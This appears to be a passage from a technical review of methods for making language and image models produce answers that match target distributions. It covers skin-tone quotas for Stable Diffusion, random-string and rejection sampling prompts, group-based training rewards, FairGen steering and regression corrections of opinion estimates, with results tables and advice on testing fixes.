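They tested this on 30 occupations with a uniform target, generating 50 pictures per occupation with the quotas and 50 without. They sorted the pictures into light, medium and dark skin, and added up the squared differences between each observed share and one third. Shares of 59, 33 and 8 per cent give a total of about 0.13, and shares of 46, 33 and 21 per cent give about 0.03. The table compares the quotas with three older methods on one version of Stable Diffusion.

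| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Quotas | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN overshot the target and ended up further from it than the uncorrected model. With EntiGen, 93 per cent of the people shown in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the words "dark skin" change a picture a lot and "light skin" hardly changes it.

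Quotas also reduced the error on the three other models tested, for example from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo. But quotas control only the prompts, so the pictures match the target only as far as the model responds to the added words. Nizam and Davis did not check whether those words also changed people's clothing, expressions or surroundings.

### Asking the model to do the drawing

Someone who has only a chat window can try asking the model to draw at random. A small improvement is to state the probability of every option. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to draw a 0 or a 1 at each of 101 target probabilities. The average distance from the target was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave both probabilities. The best wording varied by model, and longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

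In a method called Verbalized Sampling, the model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and software can draw from the list. Jang and colleagues found it about as accurate on survey questions as asking for percentages, which halved the distance from real opinion. However, the method depends on what the model has learned. Arabi and colleagues found little benefit with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because the listed probabilities were as wrong as its ordinary answers. The method also reproduces the model's estimate of the shares, so it can't match a corrective target unless the prompt states one.

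In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string of characters and work out its choice from the string. Suppose the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and the model writes "kV9q". The standard numerical codes for these characters are 107, 86, 57 and 113, which add up to 363. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and those from 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. With "kV9u", the sum is 367, the remainder is 7 and the answer is B.

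This works better than asking for a random number because, although a model may favour certain characters, the remainder combines small irregularities from the whole string. Misaki and Akiba prove that the remainders approach equal shares as the string gets longer, under certain conditions, including that the characters are chosen independently.

They tested the method on a coin with a 30 per cent chance of heads, making 100 requests at a time. They measured the error using Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms, on which a model that always answers "tails" scores 0.117. GPT-4o scored 0.117 with an ordinary prompt and 0.010 with the string. A score of 0.010 corresponds to missing the target by 12 or 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, improved from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as close to the target as a conventional random-number generator (0.0019). Newer models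 have since replaced both models.

This method makes answers longer and depends on the model's arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail to do the calculation correctly. A model can also take a shortcut and use only the first character, so the characters it picks most often bias the result again.

Xiao and colleagues adapt rejection sampling, a classical technique, into what they call verbalised rejection sampling. Software proposes A or B with equal probability, and the model decides whether to keep each proposal. For the 70/30 target, the model should keep every A and three in every seven Bs. From 140 proposals, 70 of each, this leaves 70 As and 30 Bs, so each kept answer takes 1.4 requests on average.

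The model still has to make a random decision about the Bs, but its errors affect the result less. If it keeps 53 per cent of them instead of 43, a ten-point error, the final share of B is 34.6 per cent, which is off by less than five points. For Llama 3.1, the average distance over the 101 targets and four wordings fell from 0.20 to 0.06, of which chance alone would explain about 0.03. The method is more useful as evidence of what models can do than as a remedy, because it already needs software that makes random proposals, and a developer would do better to let that software draw the answer.

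### More variety or a closer match

Rewording a request also makes answers more varied. Jang and colleagues' Prompt-Perturbed Argyle does this for surveys in which a model plays many invented people. For each person, the software picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three places for the personal details. This reduced GPT-4o's mean distance from real survey answers by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.36, with the same number of requests. Asking for percentages instead gave a distance of 0.22, so varying the prompt is worthwhile only when a researcher needs an answer from each invented person.

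The lower distance alone doesn't show that the answers moved towards real opinion, because arbitrarily spreading out a collapsed model's answers can also reduce it. Suppose the target gives option A a share q of at least one half, and B the rest. A model that always answers A is 1 − q from the target, and one that splits its answers equally is q − ½ from it. The equal split is closer only if q is below three quarters.

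| Target share of A | Distance if the model always answers A | Distance if it answers A half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 87% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The last row shows the case of American nurses. If a fix changed a model's answers from 100 female nurses to 50 women and 50 men, the distance from the workforce figures would nearly triple, although every measure of diversity would improve. The distance can grow by a larger factor when a model is already close to an uneven target. If the model gives A 75 per cent of the time and the target is 70 per cent, moving to equal shares raises the distance from 0.05 to 0.20.

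In Misaki and Akiba's experiments, using 50 paraphrases and shuffling the options worked well for DeepSeek-R1 when the target was equal shares, but less well when one option was supposed to get half or more of the answers. Shuffling cancels a preference for a position or a wording, but it gives the model no information about the share each option should get.

Jang and colleagues tested whether their shuffling did more than move the answers toward equal shares. After shuffling, the gap between invented Democrats and Republicans matched the direction of the real gap on 76 per cent of questions, up from 64 per cent. On two smaller models, the pooled answers were also closer to the distribution each model stated than to equal shares (distances of 0.29 and 0.36 for Qwen3-8B). This is reasonable evidence that some of the added variety reflected real differences of opinion. A tester can make a similar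 check by reporting the answers' distance from both equal shares and the target, before and after a fix.

### Training the model on the target

Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, which favours repeating the best one. Arabi and colleagues reward an answer according to how often the other answers to the same prompt agree with it. They collect 64 answers, and each answer x receives

reward = 2 × (target share of x − share of x among the other 63 answers).

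With the 70/30 target, suppose the model answers A 58 times and B 6 times. For each A, 57 of the other 63 answers are also A, or 90.5 per cent, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.905) = −0.41. For each B, 5 of the other 63 are also B, or 7.9 per cent, so its reward is +0.44. Training therefore makes B more likely until the shares are close to the target. Giving the whole group one score would have no training effect, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

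The same subtraction limits what the method can do for a badly collapsed model. If all 64 answers are A, they all receive −0.6, and the subtraction leaves each with zero. Training can therefore encourage a rare answer only if the model already gives it occasionally. Even a model that gives B 1 per cent of the time produces no B in about half of such groups.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic distributions for about an hour on one GPU, then tested it on 100 distributions from families not included in that training. The table gives the median distance beyond what a perfect sampler would score by chance, and scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (instruction following).

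| Method | Excess distance | MMLU, % | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.59 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.52 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.48 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Training on the target probabilities | 0.41 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward based on the other answers | 0.38 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

Training directly on the target probabilities worked nearly as well as the new reward on unseen families and fitted the training distributions better, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities, which the new reward harmed little. When the training data were instead opinion surveys and draws from urns, the new reward removed 80 to 92 per cent of the excess distance on new prompts of those kinds and lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. All of this evidence comes from one small model.

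Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the answer shares in OpinionQA. Training reduced the mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones such as politics and trust in institutions.

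### Steering an image model with a memory

*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) steers the picture while the model is making it. It computes the model's estimates of the noise to remove for "a female computer programmer" and for "a male computer programmer", and uses the difference to push the picture towards one or the other. It does this only in the middle quarter of the noise-removal steps, because the remaining steps undo a push made earlier, and pushing later makes the picture fit the request less well.

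The software groups similar requests in a memory and records the shares produced so far. If most programmers in earlier answers were men, it steers the next answer towards a woman. Independent random draws would also give the right shares in the long run, but they would vary more in small batches. With even odds, about a third of batches of ten contain at least seven people of the same gender.

FairGen reduced the reported gender bias by 68 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2 and 82 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the pictures matched the prompts almost as well as before. It also had the lowest bias of the methods tested when the target share of men was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, so it does more than add variety. But the printed scores can't all be right, because Kang and colleagues define bias as the difference between a group's share and its target. That difference can't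 exceed 0.5 when the target is one half, yet they report 0.73 for the unmodified model. The ranking of methods is therefore safer to rely on than the size of the improvement.

The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial service don't have. It also takes extra computing time and stores a numerical summary of users' requests, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

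### Correcting estimates of opinion

Researchers who want to estimate public opinion can collect the share a model gives to each answer and then correct it. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted regressions to predict the share of real people who chose an answer from the share the model gave it. They applied each regression to new questions and rescaled the results to total 100 per cent. The correction doesn't change the model's own answers, so anyone who needs individual answers has to draw them from the corrected shares.

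They compared this correction with naming a demographic group in the prompt, using three surveys and OpinionQA's score, here out of 100. For five of the models, repeatedly sampled answers scored 64.0 on average whether or not the prompt named the group, and the correction raised both averages to about 85. When the models stated percentages instead, naming the group raised the average from 80.1 to 81.1, while correcting the percentages given without the group raised it to 85.1. Across all 15 models, the correction helped in 94.8 per cent of the combinations of survey, model and method. One to ten real answer distributions were often enough to fit the correction.

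Some of the gain probably comes from giving every answer option an equal share. On the World Values Survey, with no group in the prompt, nine of the 15 corrected scores for those five models were exactly 80.3, though they had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before correction. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave no weight to the model's figures and predicted the same share for every option. Rescaling turns those predictions into equal shares, which would get the same score without a language model.

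The correction also made some good estimates worse. When models stated percentages, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, but the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2 to 84.1. A tester should therefore check each group separately and compare the corrected score with the score for equal shares.

### Checking a fix

A developer should repeat the original test with the same target, tolerance band and number of answers, but with prompts it did not use to design the fix. Gains usually shrink on unfamiliar prompts. Arabi and colleagues' reward removed 79 per cent of the excess distance on most of the training distributions and 67 per cent on the same kinds of distribution with new settings, but only 36 per cent on new kinds. For image models, the new prompts should include descriptions of whole scenes as well as short prompts such as "a portrait of a nurse". Kang and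 colleagues found that methods that did well on short prompts did much worse on detailed ones.

The second test should use prompts that already determine the answer, such as "a Black teacher" or "the Founding Fathers", because a fix that ignores context can repeat Gemini's mistake. For text, it should include factual questions with one correct answer. Misaki and Akiba warn that their random string doesn't help with such questions and could distract the model. Any change the fix makes to these answers counts as a fault, even if it makes them more varied.

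Combinations of attributes need their own test. Suppose a population consists of 40 per cent young women, 10 per cent young men, 10 per cent old women and 40 per cent old men. Software that draws gender and age separately, each with even odds, matches the population on each attribute but produces 25 per cent of each combination, a total variation distance of 0.30 from the population. To match the combinations too, it has to draw from the four combined shares. Models are also harder to steer on several attributes at once. On Stable Diffusion 2, FairGen reduced bias by 68 per cent for gender alone but by only 15 per cent for gender, race and age together.

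Finally, the developer should check the quality of the answers on tasks unlike those in the training data. Jo's model lost general knowledge after training on opinion surveys. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the knowledge test but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. For pictures, people should compare realism, clothing and setting separately for each group. A fix could produce the right number of male nurses but draw them badly, and an average across groups could hide the difference.
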